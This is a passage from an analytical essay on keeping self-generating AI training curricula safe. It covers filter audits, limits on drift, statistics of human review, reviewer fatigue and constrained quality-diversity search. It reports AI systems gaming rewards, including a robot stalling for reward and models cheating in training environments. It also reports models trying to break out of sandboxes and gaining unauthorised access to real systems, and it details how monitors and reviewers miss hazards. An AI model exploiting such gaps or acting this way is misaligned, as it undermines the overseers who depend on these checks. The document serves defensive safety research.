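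**Audits of admitted tasks.** The filter's misses are all among the tasks it admits, so reading rejected tasks can't reveal them. People need to read a random sample of admitted tasks, and repeat this during the run as the mix of tasks changes. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues similarly read generated theorems for flaws and revised the judge's instructions to penalize them. Safety audits would take more time and expertise.

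**Retraining the judge.** Audits and outside tests can supply examples for retraining the judge. Wolf and colleagues collected tasks that their probe had wrongly scored as useful, trained a second probe on them, and used the lower of the two scores as the reward. The share of the most common topic returned to 32%, its level before training, and 15% of tasks were still in the intended difficulty range, compared with 20% under the original probe. This result comes from a single run. When they used a similar new probe alone, the generator moved to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and only 1.8% of its tasks were in the intended range. A retrained judge can make errors that the old one didn't, so it seems best to keep both.

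The probe's mistakes were easy to find because running the learner gave the correct answer. A safety judge's mistakes are harder to label. After retraining the judge, designers have to screen the archive again because it may contain tasks that the old judge missed.

**Limits on drift.** Designers can penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With a penalty of $\beta$ times this divergence, the best policy for the generator is

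$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original generator. Suppose the generator can only choose between the two hazardous families and earns 1 when a task passes. The easily missed family's share would grow from 50% to 61% with $\beta=1$, and to 99% with $\beta=0.1$. A strong limit therefore slows adaptation to the filter, but it also slows the useful adaptation that keeps tasks challenging. Wolf and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Weaker limits gave more tasks in the intended range but less variety, and at $\beta=0.02$ their mathematics generator collapsed completely.

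This limit also doesn't control drift through the archive, because the penalty compares the current and original generators on the same prompt. If the archive fills the prompt with tasks that the filter missed, both generators may write similar tasks, and the divergence can stay at zero while the curriculum changes.

Freezing the generator is the strictest limit on how its weights can change. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the learner soon mastered most of the tasks a frozen generator could produce, and it ended up worse than with a trained generator, even one without a judge. In *Skill Self-Play*, freezing the generator reduced average accuracy on tool-use tests only modestly, from 66.7% to 64.6%. A loss of that size could be worth accepting for a loop that might produce hazardous tasks, provided the designers also control which tasks the archive supplies as examples.

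## How much can human reviewers check?

If a loop generates 100,000 tasks, one person spending two minutes on each would need about 3,333 hours, or 417 eight-hour days, to review them all. Two minutes is also an optimistic estimate. For example, in the OMNI-EPIC cube task where the robot earns more reward by stalling than by finishing, a reviewer would have to work out the value of waiting from the reward code and the learner's discount factor.

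People can therefore read only part of what a loop produces, and what they can conclude depends on how they pick that part.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share $p$ of all tasks is hazardous, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tasks are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random tasks, which takes 100 hours, and find nothing wrong. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, they solve

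$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives } p \approx 0.001.$$

The limit is close to $3/n$ for other sample sizes. Here it means that fewer than about 0.1% of the tasks are hazardous, so a set of 100,000 could still contain about 100 hazardous ones.

A random sample is an even weaker check on a filter that already works fairly well. The safety judge in the earlier example let through 5 of 100 hazardous tasks, so roughly 98,000 admitted tasks include only 5 hazardous ones. A sample of 3,000 admitted tasks has a 14% chance of containing any of the five. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers would need to read about 44,000 tasks, which takes nearly 1,500 hours.

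The limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every hazardous task they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 200 tasks. It covers only the tasks that existed when reviewers drew the sample, so a clean result from the first week of a run is no evidence about tasks created in the third week.

### Choosing which tasks to read

Reviewers usually find more hazardous tasks if they read the ones they expect to be risky instead of a random sample. Suppose a judge ranks all 100,000 tasks by risk, and 80 of the 100 hazardous ones are in the top 3,000. Reviewers who read those 3,000 tasks could find all 80, while a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three hazardous tasks.

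But if the top 3,000 are clean, the reviewers can't apply the $3/n$ limit to the other 97,000. They chose those 3,000 because the judge ranked them highly, and a judge that can't detect some kind of hazard will rank examples of it low.

Other ways of choosing which tasks to review miss different hazards. Reviewers can read the tasks least like those they have already read, which helps them find hazards that nobody listed in advance. However, a loop that builds on its own tasks can reach a hazard in steps so small that no single task looks new. Reviewers can also read tasks on which two judges disagree, but they won't find hazards that both judges miss this way.

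A mixed sample keeps some of the guarantee. Suppose reviewers read the 2,000 riskiest tasks and a random 1,000 of the remaining 98,000. If they find no hazardous tasks in the random sample, the hazardous share of the remainder is at most about 0.3%, or roughly 290 tasks. That limit is almost three times as loose as the one from 3,000 random tasks, but reviewers are much more likely to find a hazardous task if there is one.

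Designers can give every task a known chance $q$ of being reviewed, higher for risky tasks but never zero. Counting each hazardous task that reviewers find as $1/q$ tasks then gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of hazardous tasks. The estimate can be very unstable, though, because one hazardous task with a 1-in-1,000 chance of review counts as 1,000.

### Reviewing something larger than a task

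Reviewers can also save time by reading one item that represents many tasks. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the two minutes per task.

| What people review | Amount | Time | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 100,000 tasks | 3,333 hours | Hazards that arise only from many tasks together |
| Clusters of similar tasks | 3 tasks from each of 1,000 clusters | 100 hours | An odd task in a harmless-looking cluster |
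| Ancestors with many descendants | 500 tasks | 17 hours | Changes that later generations introduce |
| The generator's instructions | One document | Under an hour | What the generator actually writes |
| Summaries of the learner's behaviour | 100 summaries, 10 minutes each | 17 hours | Rare behaviour, and anything the summaries omit |

Clusters work well if similar tasks have similar faults, which isn't always true. The two OMNI-EPIC cube tasks have nearly the same description, so a program that groups tasks by description would put them together. But one measures the wrong distance and the other rewards stalling, so a reviewer who read only one would miss the other's fault.

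Ancestor tasks are good candidates for human review because rejecting one early could prevent thousands of later tasks. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) provides some evidence on how much descendants inherit. It describes a website where people bred pictures. The site showed each visitor 15 images, the visitor picked the appealing ones, and a program mutated and recombined those into the next 15. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. By 2010 the site had over 7,500 published images, of which 88.1% branched from another published image.

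Highly rated images had more highly rated children than images in general did (0.37 on average, compared with 0.09), but most highly rated images did not have highly rated parents. Popularity is very different from hazard, but if hazards follow the same pattern, reviewers who judge only ancestors will catch some hazardous families early and miss most hazardous tasks.

A task's ancestors can also be hard to identify. Absolute Zero shows its generator six earlier puzzles at a time, so a puzzle could have up to 216 great-grandparents ($6^3$). Sheth and colleagues add that small changes in an open-ended system can cascade, making it hard to attribute an outcome to any particular earlier step.

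The generator's instructions are short, so reviewers have no good reason to skip them. Anyone who had read Absolute Zero's prompt would have been less surprised by the "uh-oh moment". OMNI-EPIC's prompt included an instruction to do no harm, but reviewers can't tell from reading it whether the generator complied.

Summaries of what the learner did are closest to what designers care about, since they could reveal a behaviour that isn't visible in any task. Another model would normally have to write them, so reviewers would miss whatever that model missed.

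### Steering a search instead of checking it

On Picbreeder, people didn't inspect a finished collection. They chose what the search would build on next, which gave each decision more influence.

People also tire during this kind of search. Secretan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that one person lasts 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder got around this limit by letting people continue one another's work. Only about 2% of the 763 top-rated images took 20 generations or fewer in total, and the average was about 154. But the ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated images, and most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything.

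In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) had a program do most of the exploration. The task was to evolve a small neural network that drives a simulated robot through mazes with misleading dead ends. A user looked at 12 robot paths, picked promising ones, and then chose whether the program would produce a new generation, search for behaviour unlike anything so far, or optimise toward the goal in the ordinary way. Six users each produced five solutions per maze.

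| | Human choices per run | Evaluations with a human | Novelty search alone | Automated search rewarded for following the correct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 30 | 6,729 | 22,116 | 22,594 |
| Hard maze | 32 | 7,481 | 33,320 | 26,954 |

Even an automated search that earned reward for each stage of the correct route needed over three times as many evaluations as the users did (last column), so the users' advantage was not just that they could see the way out. The users also sent far fewer robots into the dead ends than the automated searches did. This result is the most relevant to safety because it shows that about 30 choices can keep a search mostly out of regions that people recognise as bad.

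The behaviours were easy to recognise here, though. Each was a line on a map, the users already knew about evolutionary algorithms, and a run took them only five to seven minutes on average. Reviewers can't recognise a hazardous programming task at a glance. Steering also reduced visits to dead ends without eliminating them, and even a few visits might be too many for a dangerous skill.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing whether such hybrids make the products of a search safer as well as easier to find. They warned that relying on people can be prohibitively expensive, and proposed that researchers find out which kinds of human input have the most influence per decision, or train a model on reviewers' preferences and use it to guide the search. In a training loop, reviewers might judge a few thousand tasks and the model would judge the rest.

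A recent experiment shows how a stand-in for human taste can go wrong. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model, which can interpret images, in place of the human users. With 1,000 simulated users, it produced a collection about as varied as the human one on the researchers' measures. One measure of visual spread was 0.665 for the model and 0.681 for people, and a measure based on captions was 0.734 for the model and 0.730 for people.

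*The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's web page, describes one run in which every picture on the leaderboard showed a drinks-can lid and had a perfect rating. Another collection had recurring areas of dense, hard-to-interpret texture. The page compares them to "fooling" images, which a network recognises with high confidence although people see nothing in them. Nobody had trained this model on individual reviewers' choices, so a model trained on those choices might do better. But a loop could still drift toward that model's errors, as with the learned judges described earlier, so people would have to keep looking at the output.

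### How carefully do people review under load?

No one seems to have measured how often people overlook a hazardous skill in a generated task. The closest evidence comes from software development, where reviewers now read large amounts of AI-written code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 proposed code changes made between January 2024 and April 2026 at one company, which had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

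The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled as the load grew. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the pattern suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for close review and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and fixes soon after a change didn't become noticeably more common. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects. These measures would be even less informative in a training loop, where a hazardous task can run perfectly and give a developer no reason to reverse it.

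Attention also fades within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, a 2022 study of code review, 106 developers reviewed code with two planted bugs in different files. The researchers swapped the order of the files, and a bug's position affected whether reviewers found it. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) attributes the loss of attention to how demanding and slow review is. Designers can partly compensate by giving each reviewer the tasks in a different order, so that the same tasks don't always come last.

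Telling reviewers to be suspicious may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reading human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. The label led people to spend more time on the code but did not change how closely they scrutinised it.

### Anthropic's review of its training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) is the most detailed public account of this kind of review at an AI company. It covers Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, which are not necessarily self-generated. The post mentions "environment owners" who built them.

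Anthropic mainly wanted to find environments in which a model could cheat, or could succeed only by cheating. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person decided what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than people could fix them.

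In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, set a common specification, and asked environment owners to test and repair their work. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it returned to training.

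That share is far above the 0.1% in the sampling example. If 10% of environments are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty environment. Random checks are therefore good at detecting common problems in a collection, though they are poor at finding rare hazards.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Its post doesn't give the number of wrong dismissals, so other designers can't get an error rate from it.

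Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments to see what effect they would have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to score well, and it did so more severely than before the training. The experiment doesn't show how many faulty environments reviewers can safely miss, because concentrating training on 80 of them is very different from leaving a few among many good ones.

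After models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect such behaviour. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. OpenAI also kept many workloads paused that month until it had moved them to stricter safeguards. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that monitoring and reducing this kind of cheating becomes harder as models advance.

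In April, Anthropic relied on the people who built its tasks to explain what they were for and to repair them. An open-ended loop would have no such people, because its tasks are generated. Discarding a faulty task is easy, but if the same fault keeps appearing, someone has to trace it to the generator or the archive.

### Adding people to a layered system

Anthropic's process uses layered review, with people as the last stage after the automated monitors. This greatly reduces how much people have to read. The judge in the earlier example flagged 2,093 of 100,000 tasks, and at two minutes each, a person could read the flagged tasks in about 70 hours.

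Human review of flagged tasks can make the loop less safe. If the loop would otherwise discard every flagged task, reviewers can only release some that the judge would have kept out. Suppose they correctly release all 1,998 harmless tasks, which makes the loop more useful, but also mistakenly release 10% of the 95 hazardous ones. The number of hazardous tasks in training then rises from 5 to between 14 and 15.

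About 21 of every 22 flags are false alarms, so reviewers soon learn to expect the next one to be false, which makes wrong dismissals understandable. Designers could require two people to agree before releasing a task. This would take another 67 hours of reading, but if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, only about one extra hazard would get through, for a total of about six. Designers could also mix known hazardous tasks into the queue to measure how often reviewers dismiss them.

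Automated screening may replace human attention instead of directing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84% while human review declined. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing a growing volume of code. Its data are correlational, so teams with too much to review may have been more likely to adopt the tools.

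The loop's designers must also decide what to do with flagged tasks while they wait for review. If the loop writes its 100,000 tasks over ten days, the judge flags about 209 a day, which would take one person seven hours to read. If the judge flagged 10% of tasks, a day's flagged tasks would take about 33 hours to read. When the queue grows, the loop can hold the waiting tasks, which slows training, or admit them, which makes the review pointless when the generator is producing the most tasks. In a related case, OpenAI chose to hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

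## Can diversity search be kept out of hazardous regions?

Filters and reviewers act on tasks that the generator has already written. Designers can also constrain the search by controlling which tasks the loop keeps and builds on. Existing methods can stop a search from keeping tasks it detects as hazardous, but stopping it from ever trying a hazardous task is much harder. The evidence comes from robots, game levels and mathematical test problems, not from tasks that might teach a dangerous skill.

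Most of that evidence concerns quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions rather than a single best one. This suits a training loop because a learner needs varied tasks.

### How MAP-Elites works

*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes MAP-Elites as the most widely used method of this kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with a search for fast robots. The user chooses a measure of performance, here speed, and a few features, such as height, weight and energy use per metre. Dividing each feature's range into intervals turns the feature space into a grid of cells. The search then goes like this:

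1. The program generates some random designs, simulates each one, and records its speed and features.
2. It puts each design in the cell that matches its features. If several designs belong in one cell, it keeps only the fastest, called the elite.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the elite there, sometimes mixing in parts of another elite.
4. It simulates the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower design, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
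5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of time or computing budget.

The resulting map shows the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and light or short and heavy. A training loop could map tasks the same way. Learnability would replace speed as the measure of performance, and the features might be the number of steps a task takes and the number of software tools it involves.

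The best design in one cell often descends from designs in quite different cells. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which a search over the whole map found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell alone. Excluding some cells from the search can therefore worsen the results in others.

The program also can't target or avoid a particular cell. Many different designs belong in the same cell, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the program has to generate a design before it can determine the design's cell. In the standard version, it simulates every design before keeping or discarding it.

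### Four ways to add a constraint

The simplest way to keep the search out of hazardous regions is to reject every candidate that breaks a rule. This works well as long as enough candidates obey the rule. If almost none do, the search has too few left to generate new ones from.

Instead of rejecting a hazardous candidate, designers can subtract a penalty from its performance. In most kinds of search, a large enough penalty has nearly the same effect as rejection, but in MAP-Elites a candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell. A hazardous task with a learnability of 0.9 and a penalty of 10 scores −9.1, but it still enters the archive if its cell is empty. The program then picks it as a parent as often as any other elite.

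In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) made the amount of violation of each constraint an axis of the map, with five intervals running from no violation to a violation of more than 1. They tested this on 18 standard mathematical problems with up to four constraints each. They ran the ten-variable version of each problem 25 times, with 200,000 evaluations per run. With one of their three settings, the search satisfied all the constraints in every run on five problems, in some runs on five others, and never on the remaining eight, although a specialised algorithm had solved all 18.

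The five problems the search always solved had only inequality constraints, which require a quantity to stay below some limit. It did badly when a quantity had to equal an exact value. That weakness might not matter for safety, since a limit on hazard is an inequality. Fioravanzo and Iacca also suspect that the search spent too many evaluations on solutions that violated the constraints.

The method keeps the best solution at every level of violation so that an engineer can see what relaxing a constraint would gain. If the axis measured hazard instead of violation, the archive would hold the most instructive task at each level of hazard, and the search would look for tasks to fill every cell, including the most hazardous. The result would be a poor curriculum, though it might help a team that wants dangerous tasks for testing a filter.

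The fourth approach keeps candidates that break the rules apart from those that obey them, and breeds from both. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to design levels for "bullet hell" games, where the player dodges huge numbers of projectiles. Plain MAP-Elites had worked poorly because some levels created millions of bullet-producing objects in a fraction of a second, which slowed the search. *Talakat* therefore keeps two populations in each cell. Feasible levels, which meet the constraints, compete on how long an automated player survives. Infeasible levels evolve toward meeting the constraints, and a level changes population when it starts or stops meeting them. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) describes this two-population method as the most common choice for generating game content under constraints with MAP-Elites.

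Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis introduced FI-MAP-Elites in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments*. It keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate archives and takes parents from each archive in turn. They used it to lay out rooms for games. A designer specifies the rooms, their sizes and the doors between them, and a layout is feasible if it meets eight constraints. An infeasible layout is scored by how nearly it meets them, and the infeasible archive keeps the highest-scoring layout in each cell.

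Sfikas and colleagues ran 102 experiments, each with ten runs of 524,288 evaluations. Feasible layouts filled 38% of the cells on average when the rooms were built from squares, 37% with hexagons, and 53% with irregular shapes that could also mutate. However, feasible layouts were much harder to find with the irregular shapes. Only 12% of those runs found one among the first 100 random layouts, and finding the first one took 4,370 evaluations on average. A search that rejected every infeasible layout would have started with an empty archive in the other 88% of runs. They didn't compare their method with such a search, so the experiments don't show how much the infeasible parents helped.

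The table shows what each method would do with a hazardous task that the search recognises as hazardous.

| Method | Does the loop evaluate the task? | Does it keep the task? | Does it make new tasks from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection after evaluation | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty | Yes | If nothing better is in the cell | If it keeps the task |
| Violation as a feature | Yes | If it is the best at that level of hazard | If it keeps the task |
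| Two archives | Yes | If it is the closest to acceptable in its cell | If it keeps the task |

### Why a second archive would breed hazards

A room layout with a missing door is harmless to store and may be one small change away from a good layout. A hazardous task may also be close to a good one, but the loop would have to store it and write variations on it to use it as a stepping stone, and many of those variations would be hazardous too. Since FI-MAP-Elites alternates between its archives, about 260,000 of the 524,288 candidates in a run would have a hazardous parent.

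The infeasible archive would also select the wrong tasks. It keeps candidates that nearly satisfy the constraints, so it would collect hazardous tasks just over the limit, which are probably the hardest for a safety judge to classify. Keeping one per cell would make that collection diverse. Averaging over constraints can also hide a serious violation. A task that meets seven of eight safety rules would score at least 0.875, even if the eighth rule forbids attacks on other people's servers.

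Designers have less need for such parents here. In the room-layout problem, feasible candidates are rare at first, so discarding the rest would leave the search with little or nothing to build on. In the earlier example of a loop that writes 100,000 tasks, only 100 are hazardous. Rejecting those 100 would leave plenty of parents, although it could cut off useful tasks that the loop can reach only through hazardous ones.

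The loop could still learn from rejected tasks without using them to generate new ones. For example, it could store a numerical fingerprint of each rejected task to recognise near-copies. The generator should not see the tasks themselves.

### Never kept or never evaluated?

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this problem, called selective discovery. The search receives a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones. It must choose which elites reproduce so that it finds high-scoring solutions for the wanted cells but never for the forbidden ones. For the benchmark, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using the "innovation engine" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), which evolves pictures to match the categories of an image-recognition network. A search might exploit similarities between categories, for instance by not breeding from pictures that look like revolvers if "rifle"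 is forbidden.

They also describe a simpler version, in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. Nobody seems to have published a run of either version, although someone may have tested the idea under another name.

The picture version lets the search evaluate and even keep a forbidden solution, as long as it scores badly, while the robot version rules out evaluating one at all. MAP-Elites with rejection meets neither standard exactly. It keeps no forbidden solution, but it evaluates every one it produces, and some could score highly.

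The rule needs to be stricter when evaluation itself can have lasting effects. A simulated robot can hit a wall without damage, while a real one may break. In a training loop, evaluating a task usually means letting the learner attempt it several times. If the attempts run in a sealed environment and don't change the learner's weights, the loop can discard the task afterwards without the learner having gained anything from it. If the loop also trains on those attempts, discarding the task doesn't undo the training. If the learner has access to live systems, even a single attempt could do harm.

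"Never evaluated" is also a very demanding standard for a long run. If $p$ is the chance that a new candidate lands in a forbidden cell, a 95% chance of no entry in a run as long as those of Sfikas and colleagues requires

$$(1-p)^{524{,}288} \geq 0.95, \quad\text{or } p \leq 0.0000001,$$

which is about one candidate in ten million.

Choosing parents carefully probably can't keep a diversity search out of hazardous regions. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) let simulated users steer a search for apartment layouts. The program took parents only from a window of 9 by 9 cells on a 64-by-64 map, and moved the window to wherever the user's latest choice lay. But it also accepted offspring that landed outside the window. With the better of two ways of presenting options, the steered search covered less of the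 map than an unguided one for all 12 simulated users, and the average layout in its archive suited each user's taste better. The experiment had no forbidden cells, so it doesn't show how often a steered search would enter them.

### Admitting a task by a cautious estimate

To avoid evaluating hazardous tasks, a loop has to predict the hazard beforehand and leave a margin for error. It could admit a task $x$ only if

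$$\mu(x) + 2\,\sigma(x) < c,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the estimated hazard, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and $c$ is the limit. With a limit of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the loop rejects the task. An uncertainty of 0.04 gives 0.28, and the loop admits it. An ordinary filter might treat the two tasks alike, since their estimates are the same.

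This rule comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune machines without trying dangerous settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. It starts from a few settings known to be safe, tries one, measures the result, and updates a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every other setting. Uncertainty is low near settings it has measured, so the region it accepts grows outward from the safe start. Applications include robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

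SafeOpt can only find the best setting that it can reach safely. A loop that followed this rule might never reach a group of excellent, harmless tasks that lay beyond a hazardous region. The rule also penalizes novel tasks, because tasks unlike any the loop has measured have high uncertainty.

The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee safety. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a task exactly on the border of acceptance has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. A loop that admitted 10,000 such tasks would expect about 230 to be over it. SafeOpt's guarantee requires a bound that holds for all tasks throughout the run, with a probability of, say, 95%. Fiedler and colleagues give a formula for a multiplier $\beta$ that achieves this. When the measurement noise matches the model's assumptions, the formula implies

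$$\beta \;\geq\; B + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $B$ is an upper limit on how irregular the hazard function can be. For $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 2.45. If $B$ is 1, the multiplier is at least 3.45, and the task with an uncertainty of 0.04 now scores 0.2 + 3.45 × 0.04 = 0.338. The loop should reject it after all.

Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used rules of thumb, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. Setting $B$ correctly is difficult. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a value makes the search over-cautious, while too low a value can lead it to try unsafe settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure these algorithms are safe in practice while they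 depend on an assumed $B$.

Researchers have proposed ways around this. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the value from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with a simpler assumption, which limits how fast the measured quantity can change. If $g(x)$ is the true hazard of a task and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two tasks, the assumption is

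$$|g(x)-g(x')| \leq L\,d(x,x')$$

for some known number $L$. If a task has a hazard of 0.1 and $L$ is 2, every task within a distance of 0.1 must have a hazard of at most 0.3.

One advantage of the theory for a loop whose generator adapts is that the bounds hold even when each choice depends on earlier results. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could even choose the hazard function, provided it is regular enough. A generator that drifted toward a judge's weak spots could make the judge's measured miss rate worthless, but these bounds would still hold as long as their assumptions did.

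### Why language-model tasks may break the assumptions

Turning a robot's joint slightly faster usually changes its movement only slightly, but small edits to written tasks often have large effects. Suppose an agent must restart a failed service, and the success test checks a server that belongs to the training system. Changing one address in the test could make the agent practise on somebody else's server. The two versions of the task would be nearly identical by most measures of distance between texts.

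If the hazard rose from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.001, $L$ would have to be at least 800. The loop could then use a known task with a hazard of 0.1 to clear only tasks within 0.00025 of it, so it could admit little except near-copies. Designers could look for a distance measure that better reflects what a task trains the learner to do, but finding one would require solving much of the original problem of predicting what a learner gains from a task.

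SafeOpt also needs a measurement of each setting it tries. A task's true hazard is its effect on what the learner can do, so measuring it would mean training on the task and then testing for dangerous abilities, but the rule is supposed to avoid training on hazardous tasks. A judge's score is easier to get, but the guarantee depends on measurement errors averaging out to zero. If a judge consistently misses some kind of hazard, repeated scoring reduces the uncertainty in SafeOpt's model without correcting the error.

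Finally, the theory assumes a fixed hazard function, but a task's hazard changes with what the learner can already do. Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that constraints suited to an early stage of an open-ended system may stop working as the agent and its environment change. A loop would therefore have to discount old measurements, which raises uncertainty and shrinks the region it can accept.

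Even without a guarantee, a margin for uncertainty seems better than none, because it makes the loop apply a stricter standard to unfamiliar tasks. But designers should measure the margin's error rates as they would for any other filter.

### Do the features measure hazard?

The map-based methods can exclude a hazard only if their features separate it from harmless tasks. People usually choose features that describe useful variety. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes features as set by expert users. In *DEI* (2026), the candidates are small programs called warriors that fight inside a shared computer memory. One feature multiplies a program's length by how long it survives. The other is the share of the memory that it reads, writes or executes. A program that only reads many locations could land in the same cell as one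 that overwrites them. That hardly matters in a game, but if overwriting were the hazard, no choice of forbidden cells could exclude the second program without also excluding the first.

More features would help separate them, but the grid grows quickly. Ten features with five intervals each would produce about 9.8 million cells, nearly a hundred for every task in a run of 100,000. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) say in *Dominated Novelty Search* that the grid also limits the search when the achievable features form a discontinuous or unbounded space, and they propose a competition method to overcome this. That method has no cells to close, so designers would need another way to mark the forbidden region.

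In *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), the program learns the features itself. One test used a robot arm with some faulty joints. The paper notes that building a competitive grid for ordinary MAP-Elites would require knowing about such faults in advance. Learned features avoid that problem, but the program learns them without labels, so none of them necessarily corresponds to hazard. Designers would still need labelled tasks to identify which parts of the learned map to close.

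A language model could score features that are hard to calculate, such as how directly a task practises breaking into computers, and the search could then close every cell with a high score. But the model's mistakes would matter more than in an ordinary filter, because MAP-Elites keeps only the best task in each cell. In the earlier example, a judge missed 5 of 100 hazardous tasks, which made up about 0.005% of the roughly 98,000 tasks it admitted. Suppose the archive has 100 cells, and the five tasks fall in different cells, where each is the most learnable task. They would occupy 5% of the archive and supply 5% of the parents, about a thousand times their share of admitted tasks.

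This is the worst case, and hazardous tasks may have no such advantage. But it is plausible early in a run if the learner has already mastered most of the harmless tasks. *Extract-QD Framework* offers a way to handle noisy evaluations in quality-diversity search, which could help when a task's score varies between evaluations, but it wouldn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

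Designers could reduce this effect by not ranking the tasks that pass. In minimal-criterion coevolution, which Brant and Stanley introduced in 2017, mazes and the agents that solve them evolve together. An agent can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one agent solves it. Candidates that meet the criterion aren't ranked against each other. The criterion for tasks could also require an estimated hazard below a set limit. The five missed tasks would then start with about 0.005% of the chances to reproduce, instead of 5%. Their share could still grow if their descendants passed the judge more often than other tasks did. The loop would also lose the pressure that makes MAP-Elites improve the tasks it keeps.

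## Can a curriculum keep the learner within safety limits while it trains?

Designers can also limit what the learner does while it trains. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated robots and simple games, where "unsafe" means causing damage during training, only one of the four meanings described earlier. In these tests, a well-chosen curriculum greatly reduced violations of the safety limits during training, but none of the methods limits which abilities the learner has at the end.

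### A budget for harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step produces a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The learner looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $D$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le D.$$

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 per trip through a crowded corridor, where it bumps into two people on average, and 6 per trip if it goes round and bumps into no one. If it is limited to an average of 0.5 bumps per trip, its best policy is to use the corridor on a quarter of its trips, which gives an average reward of 7. The robot meets the constraint but keeps bumping into people, because the limit applies to the average, and only a limit of zero would rule out the corridor.

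Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost from the reward, and they raise $\lambda$ while the learner is over budget. Here the corridor is worth $10-2\lambda$, so the robot prefers to go round once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Until then it keeps using the corridor, so a learner may do a lot of damage before it ends up within its budget.

Researchers measure that damage with constraint violation regret. If $C_l$ is the learner's expected cost in episode $l$, the regret over $L$ episodes is

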